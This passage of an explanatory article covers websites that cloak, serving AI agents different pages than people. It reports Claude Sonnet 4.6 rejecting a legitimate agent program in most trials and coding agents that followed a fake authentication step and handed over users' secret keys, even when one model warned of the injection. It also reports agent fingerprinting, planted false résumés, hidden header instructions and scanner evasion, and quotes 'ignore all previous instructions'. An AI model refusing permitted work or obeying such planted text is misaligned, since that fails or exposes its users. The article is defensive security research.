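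The researchers gave 14 models the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks and key presses. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, while a script the researchers had inserted recorded each action. The classifier used 41 measurements, including the time between actions, scroll depth and the spread of clicks across the screen.

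The study's headline F1 score of up to 96% comes from one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73 and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The most useful clues were about timing, such as how long a model took before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Timing therefore helps to distinguish models from one another, although Choudhary and colleagues did not need it to distinguish an agent from a person.

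These fingerprints depend on the harness as well as the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models and a second harness, Browser Use. The classifier scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when they trained and tested it on the same harness. It scored between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly what guessing among six models would achieve, when they trained it on one harness and tested it on the other. It scored between 0.74 and 0.81 when they trained it on recordings from both.

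The fingerprints also transferred poorly between websites. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 30% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 26% on Wikipedia. An attacker would have to collect recordings on the site in question, using each harness that visitors were likely to use. Retraining on those recordings would be quick, since fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds.

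The classifier had more trouble with models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and checked whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. For most models it did somewhat better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite had been very easy to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. In those sets, it tended to score Seed-2.0-Lite as more familiar than the models it had been trained on.

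### Random delays and fixed procedures

Since tempo matters so much, an agent could try to avoid recognition by waiting for a random time between actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this, their existing classifier's score dropped sharply as the delays grew. They then trained a new classifier on recordings that included delays, which recovered most of the lost performance. It relied more on behaviour that waiting does not change, such as where the agent clicked and how often it followed links or pressed keys like Enter and Tab.

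They also told every model to follow the same procedure: make one short search, inspect the results in order, check the product's details, and stop after choosing. In a test with four models, this cut the score from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on agents that followed the procedure raised it to 0.96, slightly above the original score.

Both measures protect an agent only until the site collects new recordings. They could still be worthwhile if the agent changed its habits often, or if the attacker couldn't easily run the same agent to record it. The experiments also test only whether a site can tell which model is visiting. Delaying an agent's clicks might hide the model, but it doesn't stop the pointer from jumping across the screen, so the site could still tell that the visitor was an agent.

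A site that can identify an agent's model can serve the altered page to that model alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that this would hide the page from auditors who use a different model. Even an investigator who sent a real agent, with a real browser and a home IP address, could receive the harmless version if the agent ran on a model the site wasn't targeting.

### Waiting for the visitor to act

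A site cannot use behaviour to choose the first page, because the visitor has not done anything yet. A script can read browser traits as soon as it runs, but by then the server has already sent the page containing it. A cloaking site can therefore either change that page in the browser after recognising the agent, or leave it alone and alter the next one.

If a site changes the page in the browser, every visitor receives the detection code. That code does not have to include the hostile text, because it can send its measurements to the server and fetch the text only for agents. However, it must still include some way to add text to the page.

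A site can decide on its server what to show a visitor by altering the next page it sends. Kang and colleagues suggest this approach for site owners who want to keep agents away from their content. The site first shows every visitor a page with nothing sensitive on it, identifies the visitor, and then decides what to send next. An attacker could do the same if the agent stays long enough to open a second page.

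Many visits may be too short for a site to recognise an agent. The UC Davis researchers tested their classifier on periods ranging from the first 5 seconds of activity to the first three minutes. Its performance levelled off after about a minute when it used both browser traits and behaviour, but only after roughly three minutes when it used behaviour alone. By then, most of the agents had finished their tasks. Identifying the model behind an agent also takes a while. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an F1 score of only 0.27 after ten recorded events (clicks, key presses, scrolls and similar actions), 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

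The user's request therefore affects how easily a site can recognise an agent. An agent that books a flight fills in a dozen fields and opens several pages, which gives the site plenty to measure. An agent that only has to summarise an article may read the page's code without scrolling or clicking at all. The site would then have little to measure except the browser's traits, which for a local agent are those of the user's own computer.

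### False alarms and possible witnesses

Suppose a cloaking site receives 10,000 visits, 300 from agents and 9,700 from people. Its behavioural detector recognises 99% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. The site will send the cloaked page to 297 agents and 97 people, so about one in four recipients is a person.

The F1 score for agents in this example is 0.86, because precision is only 75%. Precision depends on the mix of visitors. In the *FP-Agent* data, agents' runs outnumbered people's by about 13 to 1, and with that mix the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. On most websites people are the large majority, so a laboratory score can make a detector look much safer for an attacker than it would be in use. If only 30 of the 10,000 visits came from agents, the cloaked page would reach about 30 agents and 100 people.

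The attacker can show the page to fewer people by requiring stronger evidence that a visitor is an agent, but will then miss more agents. Another option is to look for visitors that declare an agent's name. The table compares these rules for the original 300 agents and 9,700 people. The detection rates and the number of agents that declare a name are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Agents that get the cloaked page | People who get it |
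|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 297 | 97 |
| Behaviour, with 80% detection and 0.1% false alarms | 240 | About 10 |
| Declared name, if 100 of the agents give one | 100 | Almost none |

A rule that checks only the browser's name rarely mistakes a person for an agent, because ordinary browsers don't send the name ChatGPT-User. A behavioural rule is harder for a researcher to fool, since the researcher has to run an agent or imitate how one behaves. But it also mistakes some people for agents and shows them the agents' page when they weren't looking for it.

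Those people may not expose the attack. Someone who sees a strange price or a false biography may complain, or may assume that the site has made a mistake. If the page differs only in text that its styling hides, most people will notice nothing, although a copy of the page has now reached a computer outside the attacker's control, where security software might examine it. People who use screen readers could be an exception. A careless detector might mistake them for agents because they often navigate by keyboard, and a screen reader may read the hidden text aloud.

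## What can a cloaked page do to an agent?

A cloaked page can harm an agent's user in three ways. It can give the agent false information, which the agent then passes on. It can leave out something the user needed, or show only an error message. It can contain instructions that divert the agent from its task, which is the most serious danger when the agent can run commands or read passwords. Researchers have tested all three, but usually on different models and often without cloaking.

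### False information

In October 2025, SPLX published two demonstrations that used only false information. For the first, it built a portfolio website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary professional biography, but visitors whose User-Agent string contained an AI name, such as ChatGPT-User or PerplexityBot, got a page describing the designer as a "Notorious Product Saboteur & Questionable Technologist" and listing made-up project failures and ethical violations. OpenAI's browser Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations. According to SPLX, neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity questioned the source.

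The designer doesn't exist, so a tool that searched further would have found nothing to contradict the page. A real designer with former clients and press coverage would be a harder target. Few people would publish a damaging false biography of themselves on their own website, so an attacker would also have to publish it elsewhere and get AI tools to read it.

The second demonstration was about hiring, where the motive for cloaking is more obvious. SPLX wrote a job advertisement, a set of evaluation criteria and résumés for five fictional candidates, each on its own page. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI visitors a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. SPLX then downloaded the résumés that people would see and gave them to the same model, which gave Carter 26 points and ranked her last.

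The other four candidates scored 78, 38, 34 and 27 both times. SPLX had changed how the model received the résumés as well as what Carter's contained, but if reading downloaded files had affected the scoring, the other scores would probably have changed too. SPLX does not report how many times it ran the test.

A human recruiter given the inflated résumé might well have ranked Carter first too, so the result doesn't show that the model judged poorly. Applicants can also exaggerate on a public résumé, but cloaking hides the exaggeration from people who might recognise it as false, including former colleagues and any recruiter who opens the page.

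### Which part of Atlas received the false pages?

SPLX presented the result as a weakness in Atlas, but Atlas can get a page in two ways. It can load the page as a browser, controlled by either the user or ChatGPT, or ChatGPT can fetch the page in the background with one of OpenAI's declared programs. SPLX's server distinguished visitors by their User-Agent string, which differs between the two methods.

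When Atlas loads a page itself, it sends the same user-agent string as Chrome on a Mac. Willison noted this in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* when the browser came out. *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* (Cirlig and Abu Daula, 2025), a technical comparison by the bot-detection company HUMAN, found the same in December 2025. Atlas included its own name only in background requests for a site's icon, which it shows in the chat panel while the agent controls a tab.

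A rule that looked for "ChatGPT-User" would therefore have missed any page that Atlas loaded as a browser. SPLX also writes that Atlas read the résumés "in its retrieval mode". So the finding very probably concerns OpenAI's declared fetch tool, which Atlas users can use, rather than the browsing agent. SPLX published no server logs to confirm this.

An Atlas user could get different answers depending on how they ask about the designer. If the user opens the designer's portfolio and asks the chat panel about it, the panel starts from the page already on the screen, which would be the harmless one. If the user asks ChatGPT to look the designer up, the answer could come from the false page. To deceive the browsing agent, a site would need to recognise it by its behaviour or browser traits. The icon request might make this easier, since a site could change the next page it sends to the same address,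 but neither SPLX nor HUMAN tested this.

### A false page among other search results

An agent that searches the web usually reads several results, so it is likely to see honest pages alongside a false one. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) measured how often false pages still influence the agent's answer. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced either the first or the first three of ten search results with material promoting a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended that brand.

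| What the researchers planted | Average success over 13 models | Success with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden statements posing as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet that the page doesn't support | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
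| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while plausible evidence often did. The experiments did not use cloaking, but the results suggest how an attacker would use it. Because no person sees the agent's copy, a cloaking site can put false claims in the main text and pose as an authority. The 14.2% success rate for a page posing as an authority is therefore probably a better guide to cloaking than the figures for hidden text. An attacker with several sites would do better still, since success rose with the number of different sources that agreed, though repeating the same source did not help.

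The choice of model mattered even more. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's brand in 31.4% of all attacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a model that resisted false product recommendations could still be misled in other tasks. In a smaller test about whether to install a "skill" (an add-on for an AI agent), GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted a fabricated skill in 17 of 18 cases when several planted sources vouched for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent program, in 8 of 10 cases that involved no attack.

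All these rates apply only if the attacker has already got the false pages into the top search results. The researchers also measured them using a simple search loop they built themselves, so the public versions of ChatGPT or Gemini might do better or worse.

### Missing text and refused pages

Chen and colleagues measured how sites treat agents and tested whether the different treatment changes what an agent tells its user. They took 331 pages that sites had altered for a declared agent and 38 that sites had refused to serve it. For each page, six models wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offers. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

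Each model produced answers from three copies of the page. The site sent two of them to a visitor identifying itself as an ordinary browser, one early and one late in the same series of requests, and the third to the declared agent. A judge model from another company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the answers and decided whether they would give a user materially different information.

The second browser copy provides a baseline. A news site's front page can change within a minute, so two summaries of it may differ even if the site treats every visitor alike. The researchers therefore calculated the effect as

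effect = share of answers that change with the agent's copy − share that change with the second browser copy,

with both shares measured against the answer from the first browser copy.

For some combinations of model and page type, the baseline reached 25%, meaning that one answer in four changed materially between two browser copies of a page even though the site had not singled anyone out. If, for example, the agent's copy changed 56% of answers and the baseline was 25%, only 31 percentage points could be attributed to the site's treatment of agents. A study without the second browser copy would attribute all 56 points to it, nearly double the effect. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the baseline reflects changes in the pages and not random variation in the models' wording.

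Refused pages changed the answer 83 to 100 percentage points more often than the baseline, depending on the model. For pages with part of the text removed, the increase was 61 to 78 points, and for pages with different content it was 31 to 60. The effect was clearly above zero for every kind of alteration and all six models. A second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons and put the effect of removed text at 58 to 68 points. This check was not fully independent, because Qwen2.5-32B had also written some of the answers.

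An agent's answer can change materially without being false. If a site refuses the agent and the agent tells its user that it couldn't open the page, the answer is very different from what the page contains, but it doesn't deceive the user. An agent that described the error page as if it were the site's content would do more harm. The judge's three labels (identical, minor and material) don't separate these outcomes. Some changes may even be improvements, since a prerendered page gives the agent text it could not otherwise read.

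The six models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, but this matters less here than it would in a test of malicious instructions, because even a stronger model cannot read text that the server never sent. A stronger model can notice that a page looks incomplete and search elsewhere, but the study gave its models one copy of the page and no way to search. It therefore measured the effect of missing text when a model cannot look for it elsewhere.

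### Published requests to AI models

Some instructions to agents are open and fairly mild. A growing number of sites publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site for language models. Some owners use the file to ask models to describe the company in a certain way, favor its pages over third-party ones, or recommend a particular product.

Chen and colleagues collected 66 such requests and had the judge model write 118 questions whose answers the requests should affect. The six models answered each question from the site's homepage and part of its llms.txt file, once with the request left in and once with it removed. The judge did not know which version a model had read.

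| Instructions given to the model | Answers in line with the site's request, request removed | Answers in line with it, request left in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 56.9% | 6.9 points |
| With a warning that retrieved text is untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | 6.7 points |

Half the answers did what the request asked even when the model hadn't seen it, presumably because the homepage contains the same sales pitch. Leaving the request in changed about 8 of every 118 answers. The effect on ordinary questions would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose questions where the request mattered.

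The warning made the models slightly less likely to give the site's preferred answer, with or without the request, but it barely changed the request's effect. One possible reason is that a sentence about how a company wants to be described looks like information about the company. A model can treat it as untrusted data and still use it. Anyone can open these llms.txt files, so they are not cloaked, but a site could put the same sentence in a page it serves only to agents.

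### A false authentication step

Zychlinski tested a more dangerous kind of instruction on coding agents, which write software and can run commands on the user's computer. The test site offered documentation for an API, an interface through which one program uses another. People got the documentation, but when the server recognised an agent, it sent a page with instructions to authenticate first by supplying a secret key from the user's computer, and a command that would print the key. The attack is designed to give the agent the real documentation after it hands over the key, so it can then finish its task.

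The agents ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and used three models current in mid-2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski reports the outcome in a single sentence, "The attack succeeded in all cases."

Zychlinski does not say how many times each model faced the page, so "all cases" could mean as few as three runs. Three successes in three runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, at 95% confidence. The paper also does not report whether Cursor asked the user to approve the command, which could have let a careful user stop it. JFrog's summary on its own site, *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*, adds no numbers.

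The test also had no baseline. It didn't measure how often the same agents send a key to an honest site that needs one, or how often they refuse when the request makes no sense. Many genuine services require a key, and a programmer who asks an agent to use such a service may want it to supply the key. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether the models missed obvious signs of an attack or followed what looked like a normal login procedure.

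Because the attack presents the theft as a step towards completing the agent's task, a model trained to reject commands such as "ignore your previous instructions" might not detect it.

### Malicious instructions and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Zychlinski's test on 2026 models, but several groups have tested newer coding agents against malicious instructions placed elsewhere, with very different success rates.

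Attacks that researchers found in use had the lowest success rates. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for text that agents can see but people cannot. One ordinary-looking bug report contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's own AI agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it. The researchers replayed 43 such attacks against five models. A small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and the other four carried out none.

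*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on instructions found on websites. The models were asked to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection, in four formats. They followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was reduced to plain text, and in 1.1% when it kept its HTML code. The code helps because it can show that a sentence sits in a comment or an invisible element. But part of the gap arose because the HTML was often too long for the smaller models, and 20.3% of those runs ended in an error. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

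Most of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were crude variations on "ignore all previous instructions". Attacks that researchers wrote for their experiments worked better. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases with malicious instructions in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in seven cases (23.3%) against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, and in five (16.7%) against Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is too small to rank the two agents.

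*Beyond the Payload* (2026) shows how much the user's request can matter when the attack is in a code repository's configuration or test files.

| The user's request | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the software environment | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 15.0% | 2.6% |

The wording of the request also affected how often Claude Code alerted the user. It did so in 38.9% of runs when asked in the standard way to prepare the environment, but in only 13.5% when the request was vague and more sociable. Zychlinski's false login most resembles this setup task, because in both, following steps that someone else wrote is an expected part of the agent's task.

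Together, these studies show that some 2026 coding agents still follow malicious instructions when the instructions fit the agent's task. They don't provide a success rate for cloaked pages or for the most capable models now available. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, the software around it, the task and the quality of the attack.

Cloaking could also make an attack harder to resist than the hidden text in some of these tests. Nakibly and Babo stopped every attack by deleting hidden comments before the model read the text. A cloaking site can instead put the instruction in an ordinary paragraph, which that defense would not remove and which an agent working from screenshots would also see. The model then loses the clue that someone hid the text from people. None of these four studies compared the same instruction in a hidden comment and in the visible text of an agent-only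 page.

### Instructions in response headers

A server can also put instructions for an agent in the response headers, the lines at the start of every reply that describe the content and tell the browser how to handle it. Browsers do not display headers on the page, so the server needs no special styling to hide an instruction there from people.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a report by the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses collected by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Headers written for AI systems usually only pointed to an llms.txt file or a similar resource. Thirty sites tried to give the model orders, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Of the other eight sites, two supplied an invented score of 94% for a job candidate and one asked the model to send its name to an outside address, according to *Шутки кончились,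 пошли эксплойты* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab.

A header can influence a model only if the agent's software passes it on. Many tools return only the body of the page, so the model never sees the headers. Others include headers, but sometimes only under certain conditions. The command-line program curl shows them if the agent adds the option for it, and an experimental fetch tool in Google's Gemini CLI can include them when a page returns an error. An agent checking whether a website is working may therefore read headers that it would not see when summarising an article.

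In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code with instructions in a test server's headers. The models detected the headers during ordinary tasks, such as checking that the site was up, but did not act on them. When the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they complied in seven of nine runs. Antipov notes that Signals Corps ran each scenario only once for each model and prompt, so the test cannot give a reliable rate. But the results do suggest that these models' resistance depends partly on how much authority the user gives the site. A request such as "follow the setup guide on this page" gives a site some of that authority, and people have good reasons to make such requests.

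Signals Corps rates the present threat from headers as low. But its scan covered only the replies that sites sent to Common Crawl's crawler, which identifies itself as CCBot. In 136 cases, the reply included a header showing that the server had classified the crawler as an AI bot. The scan would have missed a site that sent instructions only to Claude-User or ChatGPT-User and an ordinary reply to CCBot.

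## Why do security scanners miss cloaked pages?

A scanner has to request a page before it can check it, and the server chooses which version to send. To catch a cloaked page, the scanner must receive the version meant for agents and recognise that something is wrong with it. A cloaking site sends the scanner a harmless version instead, so a better detector would not change the result, which looks the same as the result for a page that isn't cloaked.

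### Four ways to scan a page

Reputation services such as Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft SmartScreen keep lists of dangerous web addresses, and browsers use the lists to warn people. The services send crawlers to suspicious links and apply a single verdict to everyone who follows the link. If the crawler gets the harmless copy, the address stays off the list for agents as well as people.

Archive scans search pages that someone else has already collected. A research team can search billions of stored pages for suspicious wording without visiting any of the sites. But the team had no control over how the archive's crawler identified itself, and it can't go back and request the same page at the same moment with a different identity.

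A sandbox opens the page in a real browser on an isolated machine, runs its scripts and records what happens. It can find text that a script adds while the page loads, which a search of the original source code would miss. But sandboxes often run in data centres, and the server can still send them a different page from the one it sends an agent.

Other security tools filter the text on its way from the website to the agent's model. These filters receive the agent's copy of the page, so cloaking does not hide the text from them. They can still miss a false biography or an inflated résumé, because neither looks like an attack and a filter with only one copy cannot tell that people get a different one. Even crude attacks are hard to recognise. When Khodayari and colleagues tested models on injected web pages, the commercial models mentioned the injection in only 25% of runs and the smallest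 open models in 5%, although nobody had asked them to look for one.

### Scanners that look like agents

A phishing scanner has to look like a human visitor. That disguise is counterproductive against dynamic cloaking, because a scanner that connects from a home IP address with an ordinary copy of Chrome will get the page meant for people, not the one meant for AI agents.

An undisguised scanner may do better than a disguised one. Zychlinski lists signs by which a site could recognise an agent, including a connection from a data centre and navigator.webdriver, a browser property that shows software is controlling the browser. Many sandboxes have both, so an attacker who sent the hostile page to every visitor with these traits would also send it to many security companies.

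The attacker therefore has to separate agents from scanners as well as from people. Zychlinski's design serves the harmless page by default, so it misses some agents. It misses almost no on-demand fetchers, because a site can identify them by name and address. It misses more of the browsing agents that run on their users' own computers. A security company could also reproduce such an agent's behaviour and browser traits by running the same agent on a home connection.

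### How researchers unmasked cloaked scams

Security researchers have studied the reverse problem, pages that hide from machines, for much longer. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained and took apart ten cloaking packages advertised on underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's network address, User-Agent string and the Referer header, which names the page the visitor came from.

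Some cloaking packages came with lists of IP addresses to avoid. One list held 54,166 addresses, mainly belonging to search engines, and cost $350 a year with updates twice a day. Another covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies, several cloud providers and universities such as MIT. A researcher scanning from MIT would have received the harmless page even if their browser looked like an ordinary visitor's.

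Invernizzi and colleagues responded by visiting each page under 11 profiles, three times each. Each profile paired a simple fetching program, desktop Chrome or Chrome on Android with a home, mobile, cloud or Google network. A classifier then compared the copies' text, images, structure and redirects. It correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 pages whose status the researchers already knew, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages as cloaked. They then applied it to 135,577 search results and advertisements for products that scammers favour, such as luxury goods and diet pills. It found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. These rates are a poor guide to the web as a whole because the sample was deliberately suspicious.

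Most of the researchers worked at Google, so they could send requests from the network that Google's real crawler uses. With AI fetchers, the vendors have this advantage.

One way to expose cloaking is to compare the copies of a page that different visitors receive. When a script in the browser chooses which version to show, an investigator can also examine that script. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest et al., 2021) used forced execution, which runs every branch of a script whether or not its condition holds. If a script shows a fake login form only after the mouse moves, forced execution reveals the form without any mouse movement. The program then took screenshots of the results and looked for versions that differed.

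Zhang and colleagues analysed 112,005 known phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found cloaking scripts on 35,067 of them, or 31.3%. The share grew from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Their detection method took about 30 seconds per site, with a false-positive rate of 1.45% and a false-negative rate of 1.75%.

The same researchers tested whether such scripts fool reputation services. They built 150 imitation PayPal login sites, hid them behind three kinds of cloaking, and reported their addresses to Google Safe Browsing, PayPal and four other organisations. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of the sites. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21, but only because SmartScreen misclassified the scrambled script as malware.

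Forced execution would also expose dynamic cloaking if the page's script contained both versions of the text. It would help much less if the server sent the hostile text only after the site had detected an agent.

### Choosing a disguise for each site

Invernizzi and colleagues used the same 11 profiles for every page. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a system that chooses a profile to suit each site. Cloaking is common enough to justify this. Earlier work cited in the paper found cloaking code in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build phishing sites.

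PhishParrot starts with a simple visit and records the domain's registration, the server's replies and the structure of the page. It then searches a database of earlier visits to similar sites and selects five that reached a phishing page and five that did not. A language model compares these ten visits and proposes headers, a country and a type of network that the site would probably accept. PhishParrot visits again with those settings and passes the response to a phishing detector.

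Over 21 days in March 2025, Nakano and colleagues ran the system on 32,487 suspicious addresses. It used 91 profiles, most often Chrome on Windows with a home connection in Japan. They compared it with two simpler systems. One always used an automated copy of Chrome on a cloud server in the United States, and the other picked a browser, country and network at random from 510 combinations. The table shows how often each system classified an address correctly with each of three detectors.

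| Detector | Cloud browser | Random profile | PhishParrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | 58.9% | 64.4% | 92.7% |
| VisualPhishnet | 50.8% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| StackModel | 54.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

About 47% of the addresses were phishing sites, so a system that always answered "not phishing" would have been right 53% of the time. With the cloud browser, the detectors were barely more accurate than that, and one was less accurate. Every column used the same detectors, so almost all of PhishParrot's advantage came from receiving the right page.

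Choosing a profile at random helped very little, which suggests that a scanner has to resemble the people a site is targeting, not just any ordinary person. Similarly, a scanner that passes for a generic AI agent could still miss a page served only to one company's fetcher.

Cloaking may also have skewed the accuracy figures. Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 engines on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from antivirus companies, flagged it as malicious within a week. But cloaking can hide a phishing page from engines that visit the address. If PhishParrot exposed a phishing site that fewer than five engines flagged in that week, the experiment would have recorded a false alarm.

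Zychlinski suggests using adaptive crawlers of this kind against sites that cloak for agents, and also proposes honeypot agents, which are decoys that raise an alarm when a page tries to make them use or send data they shouldn't. Both ideas could work against sites that identify agents by name, browser traits or behaviour, but not against sites that require visits to come from a vendor's IP address.

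### Searches for prompt injection in 2026

In 2026, three groups reported finding instructions to AI systems on real websites. Their findings depend on which visitor collected the pages.

Google (2026) searched several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each holding two to three billion pages. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it belonged in the document, and people reviewed the results.

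Google found pranks, requests to promote a business, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete a user's files. One page was designed to lure AI readers to another page that never finished loading. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google didn't publish the number of malicious pages, so the increase could be only a few pages, and some of it may reflect changes in which pages Common Crawl collected.

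Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 possible injections and confirmed 12,075 after manual review. These came from 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by network address, and found another 3,312 injections. Across all three sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or the model's own instructions.

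Both studies relied on copies that websites had sent to CCBot, so, like Andrews's scan of headers, they miss text that sites serve only to particular AI fetchers. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl would not capture agent-targeted cloaking. Censys and Shodan miss it too, because they use their own scanners and not an AI company's fetcher.

CCBot may capture some cloaked pages. Many site owners regard it as an AI crawler because companies train models on its archive, and Andrews found servers that had labelled it as an AI bot. A site that checks visitors against a long list of AI names might therefore send CCBot the page meant for agents, and that page's text would end up in the archive.

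Common Crawl also has gaps unrelated to cloaking. Google notes that Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that ask not to be crawled, so it contains little social media. In a test by Chen and colleagues, 25.3% of popular sites refused a visitor that identified itself as CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, but served the same visitor when it identified itself as Chrome. Sites may refuse the real CCBot less often because they can check its IP address.

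*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, drew its cases from what it calls "large-scale real-world telemetry". For a security company, that usually means data from its customers' traffic and its own crawlers. Such data can include pages exactly as people's browsers received them, but it would miss a page served only to agents unless the company inspected an agent's traffic or sent a crawler that the site classified as an agent.

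Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building and hiding injected instructions, some of which add the text only when the page runs. The most elaborate case, from December 2025, was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained a hidden message to an AI system that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, with the word "APPROVED" repeated. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack succeeded against a working ad-review system.

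That page was aimed at a scanner. A scanner that uses a language model to read pages can be manipulated by hostile text, just as an agent can, so a site can defeat it either by hiding the text meant for agents or by writing hostile text specifically for the scanner.

### What the absence of serious attacks means

Google saw few advanced techniques in Common Crawl and concluded that attackers had not yet put them into large-scale use. That is a fair reading of the archive, but pranks would be over-represented there. Someone who steals passwords has every reason to hide the text from researchers, and can do so with very little work by checking a visitor's name, while a prankster who hides a joke in a page's code has little reason to care who finds it. Serious attacks could therefore be more common than they appear in the archive.

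The searches also relied on lists of known phrases. Zychlinski's false authentication step reads like ordinary documentation, so either list might have missed it even if the site had sent the page to everyone. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, and instructions inside images, and they call their count a lower bound.

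None of this is evidence that many cloaked attacks exist. In Chen and colleagues' survey, ordinary browsers also received nearly all of the text addressed to AI systems, although the survey would have missed most sites that show such text only to requests from an AI vendor's IP address.

### Twenty visits to one page

Repeated visits can expose some cloaking sites but not others. Suppose a site shows its cloaked copy to one agent-like visit in ten, and a scanner that looks like an agent visits 20 times. If the site makes a fresh random choice at each visit, the scanner has a 90% chance of missing the cloaked copy each time. The chance that it gets the copy at least once is

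1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

If a site serves the cloaked copy on a random 10% of visits, a scanner has an 88% chance of receiving it at least once in 20 visits, and a more than 95% chance in 29. If the site instead makes this choice once per network address and reuses it, a scanner making all 20 visits from one address has only a 10% chance. Spreading the visits over four addresses raises the chance to 34%, and reaching 88% takes 20 addresses. If the site serves the cloaked copy only to addresses in the agent vendor's own range, an outside scanner will never receive it.

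A clean result therefore means something different in each case. The table's last column is based on a 1% chance, before scanning, that the site was cloaking in the way described.

| The site's rule | Chance that 20 visits obtain the cloaked copy | Chance that the site is cloaking after 20 clean visits |
|---|---|---|
| A new random choice at each visit | 88% | 0.12% |
| One choice per address, with all visits from one address | 10% | 0.9% |
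| Only the vendor's own addresses | 0% | 1% |

Twenty clean visits are good evidence that a site isn't serving a cloaked page at random. They do almost nothing to rule out a site that remembers visitors' IP addresses, and nothing to rule out one that serves the cloaked page only to the vendor's IP range. The scanner's operator usually doesn't know which rule a site uses, so the number of visits alone is a poor measure of how thorough a scan was.

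Real cloaking sites have used similar rules. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.6% of the phishing sites with cloaking scripts displayed content at random. Two of the packages that Invernizzi and colleagues examined recorded visitors' IP addresses and served the page meant for crawlers to anyone who returned within 24 hours. A scanner that visited 20 times in a day from one address would have had only one useful visit against those packages.

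These rules also differ in how many potential victims the attacker loses. A site that shows the cloaked copy to one visit in ten loses nine-tenths of them. A site that requires a vendor's address still reaches almost all of that vendor's fetchers, and its rule is the one an outside scanner cannot defeat. The random rule makes more sense against local browsing agents, because they connect from ordinary home addresses and the site cannot identify them that way.

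Repeat visits also take a lot of resources. Visiting each of the 1.2 billion addresses in Khodayari and colleagues' sample 20 times would take 24 billion requests. A security company can visit a suspicious page 20 times, but it first needs a reason to suspect that page, and seeing a harmless copy doesn't give it one.

### Clean when scanned, altered when used

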